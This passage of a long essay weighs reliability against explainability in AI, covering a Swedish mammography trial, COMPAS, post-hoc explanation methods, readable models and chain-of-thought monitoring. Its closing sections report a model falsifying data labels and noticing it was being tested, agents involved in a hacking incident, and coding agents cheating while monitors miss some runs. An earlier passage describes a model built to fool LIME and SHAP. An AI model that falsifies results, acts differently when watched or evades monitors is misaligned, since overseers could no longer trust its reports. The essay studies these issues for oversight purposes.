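| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
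| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant and came with no increase in false alarms. An interim analysis had also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

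The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

Radiologists working with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some may have become dangerous later, in which case finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused any harm, and those women were treated unnecessarily. The researchers plan to study later screening rounds, which should help to show how many of each there were.

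So doctors can learn a lot about an AI system's value without an explanation of how it works. But the trial did not test whether they should rely on the AI's conclusion alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a marked area on an image gives a radiologist something specific to check. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

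### What a clean record can rule out

Rare failures are harder to test for. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2020 that a system can be right nearly all the time and still not deserve to be called reliable, because it makes a few of what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with software that identifies criminal suspects from their faces. If the software has an excellent record and then names one innocent person, its accuracy hardly changes, but Humphreys would say that this error alone can be reason to stop calling it reliable.

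A system with a perfect test record can still make many errors when it is widely used. Suppose it has a fixed probability p of failing on each use, and failures are independent. The probability that it gets through 3,000 trials without failing is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p shows that the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is about 0.1%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

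| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a system that fails once in every 10,000 uses would pass a test of 3,000 trials about 74% of the time, and would then fail around 100 times in its first million uses. Even if none of the 53,043 women in the Swedish study's AI group had suffered a particular kind of failure, the rate could still be as high as 56 in a million.

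The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Anyone trying to fool the system will look for cases where it fails, so its failure rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack.

Durán replies to Humphreys by separating bad luck from systematic error. If a system makes a terrible mistake, he argues, people should run it again under similar conditions. A glitch is unlikely to happen twice, so if the mistake recurs, something is probably wrong with the system. People should then ask which reliability indicator was faulty. If a better one is available that would undermine their belief in the output, they have to adopt it. For example, a police force that relied on Wu and Zhang's facial measurements would have to stop using them once it knew of sounder theories of crime.

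Rerunning the system is less informative than Durán suggests. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so they will repeat a mistake even if mistakes of that kind are rare. Rerunning can rule out a temporary hardware fault, but a hospital also needs to know how many other patients the mistake affects. The rest of his reply is mostly about how people should revise their beliefs after a disaster, which does little to help them foresee one.

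Sometimes nobody has thought of the right indicator. NarxCare, which American doctors use to assess patients' risk of opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name. Durán suggests that doctors should scrutinise critical outputs like this one, for instance by checking the patient's medical history, and he accepts that this partly returns to relying on human judgment. Such scrutiny also looks a lot like asking for reasons. If the system had listed the prescriptions behind its score, Kathryn could have spotted the problem herself.

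Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also argues that rare, serious errors are a problem for every theory of when to believe an algorithm, and he seems to be right. Seeing the reasoning gives people another chance to catch a rare error, but they will still miss some, as they did in the earlier example of the flawed arguments.

The more harm a failure would do, the lower the failure rate has to be. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise earlier versions of computational reliabilism for not discussing how to set the threshold for reliability. They argue that it should rise with the moral stakes, and that people may need to consider false positives and false negatives separately. A failure rate of one in 1,000 might be fine for a program that sorts photographs but unacceptable for one that decides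 where a police officer can walk without being exposed to radiation.

### When conditions change after the test

A test record describes how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996 because it reused software from Ariane 4. The software tried to store a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small for it, though the number had always fitted on Ariane 4. Nobody had adequately checked whether the software suited the new rocket's different flight path.

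Durán deals with such cases by making reliability conditional on the circumstances. Facial recognition software that works well on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks people should then suspend their judgment that the software is reliable until the masks come off or the developers have adapted it. The failure doesn't show that the software is unreliable on uncovered faces, just as being unable to make out a barn in fog doesn't show that someone has bad eyesight.

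This advice is sensible for anyone who notices that conditions have changed in a way that matters, but the Ariane engineers did not notice. A hospital might also replace its scanners, or start seeing patients from a different population, without realising that the change affects its AI system. The comparison with aspirin is weakest on this point, because aspirin remains the same compound while developers update software, and an updated model may behave differently from the one that passed the trial. London's answer was to keep auditing, and Kristina Lång, the Swedish trial's lead author, likewise told ecancer that screening programmes should monitor AI continuously.

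Knowing something about how a system works can show people which changes to worry about. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers. Its software is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so in a contaminated laboratory the map could miss a source that isn't solid. An officer who knows about this limitation can use the map safely, while one who knows only that it did well in tests might walk into danger. Whether the map is a reliable source of beliefs can therefore depend on what its user knows about the software.

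Most users can't investigate such limitations themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would receive a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect. This is much less than a full explanation of each output, but more than a test score. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism can't entirely avoid the demand for transparency.

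### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Hatherley and colleagues object that London is too quick to assume that accurate systems will improve patients' health. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis only if a doctor believes it and acts on it. Studies of algorithm aversion have found that people sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even when they have seen it perform well and would get better results by following it. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore.

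Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time, a readable one 90%, and doctors working alone 80%. If doctors follow the opaque system in 50% of cases and the readable one in 90%, and otherwise use their own judgment, they will be right 87.5% of the time with the opaque system and 89% with the readable one. These figures are invented, and the results hold only if doctors reject advice at random. With slightly different figures, doctors would be right more often with the opaque system.

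Doctors also want different things from AI. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious regions for them to examine and didn't mind if it was less accurate. Patients may have different priorities, since members of two British citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

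Hatherley and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that readable models often lose little or no accuracy. If she is right, doctors would rarely have to choose between readability and accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque systems, which they agree could bring substantial benefits.

Their objection works against anyone who would choose a system by its accuracy in the laboratory. It is less clear that it counts against London, who wanted trials in real clinics with outcomes that matter to patients. Such trials would pick up the effects of doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice. In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI helped patients. The Swedish trial has partly filled that gap by measuring what radiologists and AI achieved together. A trial could also settle whether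 doctors do better with a readable system.

### Relying on a system and trusting it

Some philosophers think a good record can justify using an AI system but not trusting it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as a belief in the other party's goodwill. Someone may be annoyed when her car won't start, but she would be wrong to feel betrayed by it, as she might feel betrayed by a doctor who lied to her.

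Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust require explanations but argues that these are the wrong kinds to have towards AI. In an interview on ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he used the example of asking a friend to look after a cat. To trust the friend fully, the owner has to understand something about why the friend would do it. Baron doubts that current AI systems have goodwill or moral commitments, so he thinks it would be a mistake to trust them in this way. Relying on something without constantly questioning it is a more modest kind of trust, and it needs only good evidence that the thing works.

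Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, meaning that their experience of the system is a good guide to how it will behave in future. Robertson (2025) defends this claim in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Ning Fan disagrees and holds that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate to trust.

Much of this dispute is about what to call trust, which a hospital doesn't have to settle before deciding whether to use a system. But it matters a great deal whether a system's past success is good evidence that it will be reliable in the future. Duede (2022) argues that past success alone can't justify scientists in relying on deep learning models. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, responds to a similar worry about AI in science by arguing that all inductive reasoning carries some risk of error, with or without AI.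 He thinks demanding full transparency from AI may therefore be asking too much.

Baron's example suggests when a track record is enough. He imagines that someone finds an alien device in a field and discovers over time that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. Nobody can explain how it works, but he thinks it would be perfectly reasonable for her to rely on it. That seems right, because she tastes every dish and soon finds out when a recommendation is bad, and a bad one ruins no more than a dinner. If the device recommended drug doses instead, a mistake could kill someone before she knew how often it failed.

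## The case for models simple enough to read, and what they cost in performance

A good test record is least reassuring when a single mistake can kill someone or keep them in prison. For such decisions, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complex to understand or its workings are secret. An interpretable model is constrained so that the people who use it can understand it. For a table of records, that usually means relying on only a few facts, since people can keep about seven things in mind at once.

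### Rudin's reasons

Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by looking at what a model had learned, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

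Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that some accurate models will be readable. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one that people can read. She suspects this happens often, but doesn't claim to have proved that it always does.

Rudin objects to explaining a black box after the fact. A common method is to train a simpler model to imitate the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original only 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That seems too strong, since doctors use many tests that are wrong more often. But doctors usually know something about which patients a test fails on,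 whereas someone reading an explanation rarely knows whether it is one of the wrong ones.

A simple model that imitates an opaque one can also match its outputs while relying on different information. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

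Rudin's other reasons are more practical. A judge often knows things that a score leaves out, and can't easily account for them without knowing what the score includes. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Complicated models also need many inputs, and people make mistakes typing them in.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

When Rudin was writing, researchers were publishing many post-hoc explanation methods. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory.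 It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose a model gives a patient 0 risk points for having neither of two symptoms, 10 for a fever alone, 20 for a cough alone, and 50 for both. For a patient with both, the fever adds 10 points if SHAP counts it first and 30 if it counts it second. SHAP averages the two, so the fever's share is 20. The cough adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30, and the shares add up to 50. A different model that always gave 20 points for a fever and 30 for a cough would get the same explanation for this patient, but it would give a patient with only a fever 20 points instead of 10. The explanation therefore accounts for this patient's score without showing how the model would score patients with different symptoms.

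Saliency maps can be even less informative. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one marking the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look nearly identical. She argues that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by scrambling a network's learned numbers. Maps made with a method called Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but maps made with Guided Backpropagation hardly did. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite this result against Rudin because it shows that researchers can tell better methods from worse ones. But a map that passes this test may still explain the network poorly.

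Two years later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner could design it to fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers built a model that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever a trained classifier detected an altered record. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature, although SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

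These experiments are good evidence that a post-hoc explanation can't establish that a model is safe, though it can still reveal that a model is bad. Rudin herself describes a network that read chest X-rays partly by noticing the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine. She thinks that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Crook and colleagues likewise say that saliency maps can be enough to show that a network is relying on something irrelevant.

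It is possible to distrust these explanations, as Rudin does, without accepting her solution. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of opaque medical AI can give doctors a false sense of understanding. But they were willing to accept opaque systems and thought regulators should focus on whether those systems had proved safe and effective in clinical trials, a view close to London's.

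### COMPAS and a three-rule model

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. A user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies.

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
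| More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| None of the above | No arrest |

Rudin reports that the two are about equally accurate on the Florida data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

Although the list looks like something a person might have made up, CORELS searched for the one that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

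λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take too long to be practical, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for typing errors. If people enter each input wrongly 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 inputs contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three inputs it is about 3%. Most errors probably won't change the decision, but if the formula is secret, nobody outside the company that owns it can tell which ones do. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, was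 refused parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of his inputs, but couldn't prove how much it had mattered because he didn't know how COMPAS weighted that input.

This is a strong case against keeping such a score secret, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model. Experts designed COMPAS without a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. So the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a complex model that has learned from a great deal of data. In other studies she cites, simple and complex models were about equally accurate at predicting rearrest.

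Rearrest is also very hard to predict. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was about 65% accurate, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate. When much of an outcome depends on things that no record contains, a complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one.

A readable model can also be objectionable. The three rules predict that every 19-year-old man in the data will be arrested, even if he has never committed an offence. Because the rules are readable, though, his lawyer can see this and ask the court to disregard the prediction.

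### Reading an additive model

An additive model scores each fact separately and adds up the scores. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts one point for being 40 or over.

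| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The risk of arrest is 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age. His score of 2 gives a risk of 73.1%. At 45 he would lose a point for his age instead of gaining one, and his score of 0 would give a risk of 26.9%. If a judge knows that two of the three arrests were cases of mistaken identity, she can remove them and see that the 22-year-old's score drops to 1 and his risk to 50.0%, which she couldn't do with COMPAS.

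More flexible additive models replace the points with curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses bicycle rentals as an example. The prediction for a given hour is

average rentals + effect of the hour + effect of the temperature + effect of the humidity + …

and a reader can look up each effect on its own graph. In the paper's model, 8 a.m. on a working day adds 246 rentals. Suppose the average is 190, the temperature adds 40 and the humidity takes away 30. The prediction is then 190 + 246 + 40 − 30, or 446 rentals.

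On a day off, however, 8 a.m. lowers the prediction by 122 rentals because few people are commuting. An ordinary additive model has only one curve for the hour, so it can't represent both patterns. One solution is to add terms that each depend on two variables, as Caruana and colleagues did for their pneumonia patients. These terms improve accuracy, but they spread the effect of the hour across a curve and several coloured grids. The 2026 paper instead draws one curve for working days and another for days off.

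Its developers asked 25 people questions about the effect of the hour. Participants answered 54% correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the grids. The study was small and didn't vary the order in which people saw the two kinds of model, so the difference is uncertain. But many people can misread even a model that is simple enough to read in principle. With the easier graphs, participants still got nearly half the answers wrong, although about half of them described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

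### How much accuracy is lost on tables

Rudin was right that the loss in performance is often small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. A readable model can still perform worse, but it doesn't have to.

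INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, adapted from an article by François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens, describes a widely reported comparison of models on about 100 datasets. It says a readable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of them. In the underlying study, however, the best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of 90 datasets, or 69%. The study's main measure was the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The article's claim is consistent with this result if it counts small losses as no loss, since most of the gaps were small, though a few were very large.

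The study set a strict limit for readable models of seven rules, branches or weights. It also tried more kinds of black box than readable model and picked the best of each on the test data, which gives black boxes a slight advantage by chance. The performance gap tended to be larger when no straight line could separate the two groups in the data, and smaller when the data contained a lot of irrelevant information, which fits the COMPAS result.

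A smaller comparison shows how much the gap can vary. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested several models on seven datasets. The table compares XGBoost, a popular black box that combines many decision trees, with the better of two traditional readable models, a single decision tree and logistic regression. It uses F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | XGBoost | Best traditional readable model | Gap |
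|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers will leave a bank | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Who is a good credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Who has a high income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Which emails are spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| How good a car is | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Which trees cover a plot of land | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Which phase of a gesture someone is in | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

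A bank could reasonably accept the loss in performance on credit risk for a model that it can explain to customers. On gesture recognition, a model simple enough to explain would score nearly a third lower. But Rudin's claim was about data in which each column is meaningful, and the gesture data are recordings of movement, where no single column means much by itself.

Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTab to close the gap. It scores 0.634 on gestures, almost as much as XGBoost, and they call it fully interpretable. It is a neural network whose final step adds up a set of learned features, and a separate program then looks for a rule to describe each feature. These rules are post-hoc explanations, and they are incomplete. The ones listed for the income data cover between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate a feature, and for some features the program finds no rule at all. On the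 land-cover data, an average decision involves 115 features, too many to keep in mind. By Rudin's standard, XNNTab's score doesn't show that a readable model can match XGBoost on gestures.

Readable models seem to lose more performance when they predict a quantity instead of a category. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost beat an ordinary additive model on 12 of the 14 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 that involved predicting a category. Using several curves for each input instead of one typically closed about a third of the gap.

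### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons predate tabular foundation models, the best black boxes now available for tables. Developers train these neural networks on millions of rows from many datasets, often artificial ones. The user gives the network a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. These models are even more opaque, because there is no separate model of the user's own data to examine.

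*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public leaderboard with 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A model rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 91% for a 400-point lead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings from this autumn. The highest-rated readable model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model with curves.

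| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM | How much lower the best model's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | No | 1,410 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | No | 1,000 | 19% | 28% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The EBM usually loses by a small margin to LightGBM, which was close to the state of the art until recently. Foundation models now almost always beat the EBM, and the last column suggests that the margin matters. Where the EBM's error is 10 units, the best model's is typically about 8. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a similar ranking, with foundation models well ahead of tuned decision trees. As recently as mid-2025, the foundation models that Erickson and colleagues tested did best on small datasets,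 and some couldn't handle large ones. Choosing a readable model therefore gives up more performance now than when Rudin wrote, even though readable models haven't become any worse.

She could fairly object that the leaderboard leaves out the work in which readability helps most. Every model gets the same fixed table. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they do no feature engineering, which means reworking the columns into more useful ones, and that it could change the ranking. In the New York project, reworking the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The leaderboard also uses only datasets in which test cases resemble the training cases, so it wouldn't reveal a black box that had learned to rely on something like the word "portable" and failed at the next hospital. But an analyst can rework the columns for a foundation model too. Her argument depends on a team with a readable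 model ending up with better predictions than an equally skilled team with an opaque one, and no comparison here tests that.

The largest of these recent studies can't settle the question either, because it compared readable methods only with one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. The "interpretability tax" it describes is longer training time, not lower accuracy. EBMs and a method that searches for mathematical formulas were usually best for predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best for predicting categories. Anyone who tries just one readable model on a classification problem may therefore overestimate how much performance they would lose by choosing readability.

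Opaque models can also help people build readable ones. In the 90-dataset study, small models trained on a black box's predictions did slightly better on average than those trained on the original outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. When the small model makes the decisions itself, it doesn't matter whether it is faithful to the black box.

### Images and text

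Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin argues that image models can still avoid being opaque. Her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat look like those of other clay-colored sparrows. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the computation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, a reader can see only that the network found two heads similar, not why, because the layers that measure similarity are as hard to follow as those of any other network.

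*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared models that predict a reviewer's rating from the words of the review. Performance improved as the models became less interpretable, with some exceptions.

Crook and colleagues think that some tasks involve patterns too complex for any simple model to learn. For decades, researchers tried to write down by hand the features that matter in images and language, with poor results, even though almost everyone can see and speak. Networks that learned their own features did far better. This is good evidence that a short list of rules couldn't hold a conversation or summarise a patient's notes. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, medicine, credit and the power grid, and none of them requires a model to generate text.

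### Language models with fewer connections

No readable model performs nearly as well as today's language models, but researchers have tried to make small language models easier to follow. In an ordinary language model, almost every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, and each unit takes part in many unrelated tasks. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described models they had trained with nearly all connections set to zero. In the most extreme model, about one in 1,000 remained.

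They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do a particular task. One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model first detects the opening mark and identifies it as single or double. Later, it copies the type from the opening mark. The researchers could follow this mechanism from beginning to end, and the model failed when they removed it. On average, the parts they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

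These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao put the best of them at roughly the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. Adding connections makes a model more capable but harder to follow. Making the whole model larger improves both capability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep it understandable beyond tens of millions of connections, while commercial models have many billions. The researchers also explained only simple behaviours, so even these models are only partly readable. As an alternative, they have tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, hoping to use the first to study particular behaviours of the second.

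### Reasoning without text

Other researchers are making models harder to read in order to make them more capable or efficient. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described Coconut, a method that lets a model reuse an intermediate result without writing it down. At the end of a pass, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The activations can represent several possible next steps at once, while a word would commit the model to one.

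Coconut's results with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, were mixed. On logic puzzles that require planning ahead, it was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning, and it needed about 14 steps instead of 49. On primary-school maths problems, it was right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the other model. The researchers could translate some of Coconut's activations into likely words, but these showed only part of its reasoning, while the other model wrote out its reasoning in full.

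A second approach repeats some of the layers before the model produces each word. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It did better on reasoning tests when it repeated the layers more often, up to about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters uses. It gets some of the benefits of a larger model without writing a longer chain of thought, so none of the extra reasoning appears in the text. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra's looped architecture are right, one of the most capable commercial models already uses this approach.

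Developers therefore have a commercial reason to move away from reasoning in text, especially since keeping it readable may take extra computing power. Coconut's lower score in maths suggests that doing so doesn't always improve performance, but it was tested on GPT-2, which is far too small to show what happens in current models.

### Choosing by the kind of task

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal of hers would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between tasks that nobody can know it without measuring it.

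A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting, but only if people make good use of what they can read. Suppose a black box makes 1,800 mistakes in 10,000 cases and a readable model makes 2,000. To end up with as few errors, people using the readable model have to catch at least 200 more mistakes than they would with the black box, or 10% of the readable model's mistakes. They also have to avoid overruling many correct answers. If the black box makes only 1,600 mistakes, they have to catch at least 400 more, or 20%.

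A readable model should be the starting point for predicting rearrest or deciding who gets a loan, because the accuracy gap is usually small and the people affected have a strong interest in seeing and disputing the reasons. The case is weaker for predicting quantities, such as how long patients will stay in hospital, where readable models tend to lose more accuracy and foundation models are improving quickly. A hospital should measure the difference on its own records before deciding. Insisting on a fully readable model for reading mammograms would mean giving up systems that have done well in a large trial.

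Rudin's stricter rule would still allow people to use a language model to summarise a patient's notes or discuss a diagnosis, because no readable model can do these things as well. But people also use language models for narrower jobs. If a hospital wants to rank patients by their risk of dying from pneumonia, and already has their age, blood pressure and test results in a table, it can try an additive model first. Doctors can then check what the model has learned about asthma before anyone relies on it.

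## The case for reading a model's written reasoning as imperfect evidence

A hospital that summarises patients' notes with a language model can't read the model as its doctors could read an additive one, but it may be able to read the model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at rival AI companies, argued in 2025 that this text is worth reading, even though it leaves things out, because a model sometimes writes down something that its answers and actions don't reveal. They accept that anyone who relies on it will miss some misbehaviour, but they think the same is true of every known way of overseeing AI, so they want people to use it alongside other methods.

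For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, access to GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo could also read Astra's chain of thought, and at the highest reasoning setting about half of the samples mentioned that the model was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo decided that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Someone who saw only the labels would have concluded that Astra was far more trustworthy than Sol.

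Davies and Bearman also cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents. The system wasn't running at the time, so this is the company's judgment of what would have happened.

### Detecting a fault without explaining the answer

In July 2025, Fazl Barez and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is not an explanation, because it can be coherent and still omit or misstate what drove the answer. They surveyed research on chains of thought and found that many papers overlooked this. According to Li and colleagues, roughly 25% of the surveyed papers treated a chain of thought as a way to interpret the model, and the share was higher in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems. A doctor who reads a chain of thought this way may trust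 a diagnosis too much.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, which suggests that their positions are compatible. The positions concern different uses of the same text. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that "establishing faithfulness is not necessary for most practical purposes". They point out that every partial view of an AI agent, such as a record of some of its actions or the activations in one layer, leaves something out. They care about whether a reader can use the view to determine something specific, such as whether the model will cause harm.

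Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university that audits an AI tutor. The university wants to know when a false claim about an expert's opinion has swayed the tutor's answer, and it also wants to show students how the tutor reached its answers. In the researchers' own test, a monitor (a second AI model that reads the first one's output) caught every swayed answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the university could use a similar monitor to flag swayed answers for review. But it could not present the tutor's reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answers, because no test had shown that the reasoning was such an account.

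Someone who reads a model's reasoning only to detect faults can still become falsely confident, because a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 1% of its runs, its reasoning mentions the cheating in 80% of those, and a monitor catches every mention but also flags 1% of the honest runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor flags 800 of the 1,000 that involve cheating, along with 990 honest ones. A person who checks the flagged runs will find cheating in 45% of them, compared with 1% of runs picked at random, but will miss the 200 cheating runs whose reasoning doesn't mention it.

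If only 40% of the cheating shows up in the reasoning, 29% of the flagged runs still involve cheating, so they are worth checking. But 600 cheating runs now look clean, three times as many as before, and a reader can't tell from those runs that the monitor has become less useful.

### What automated monitors catch

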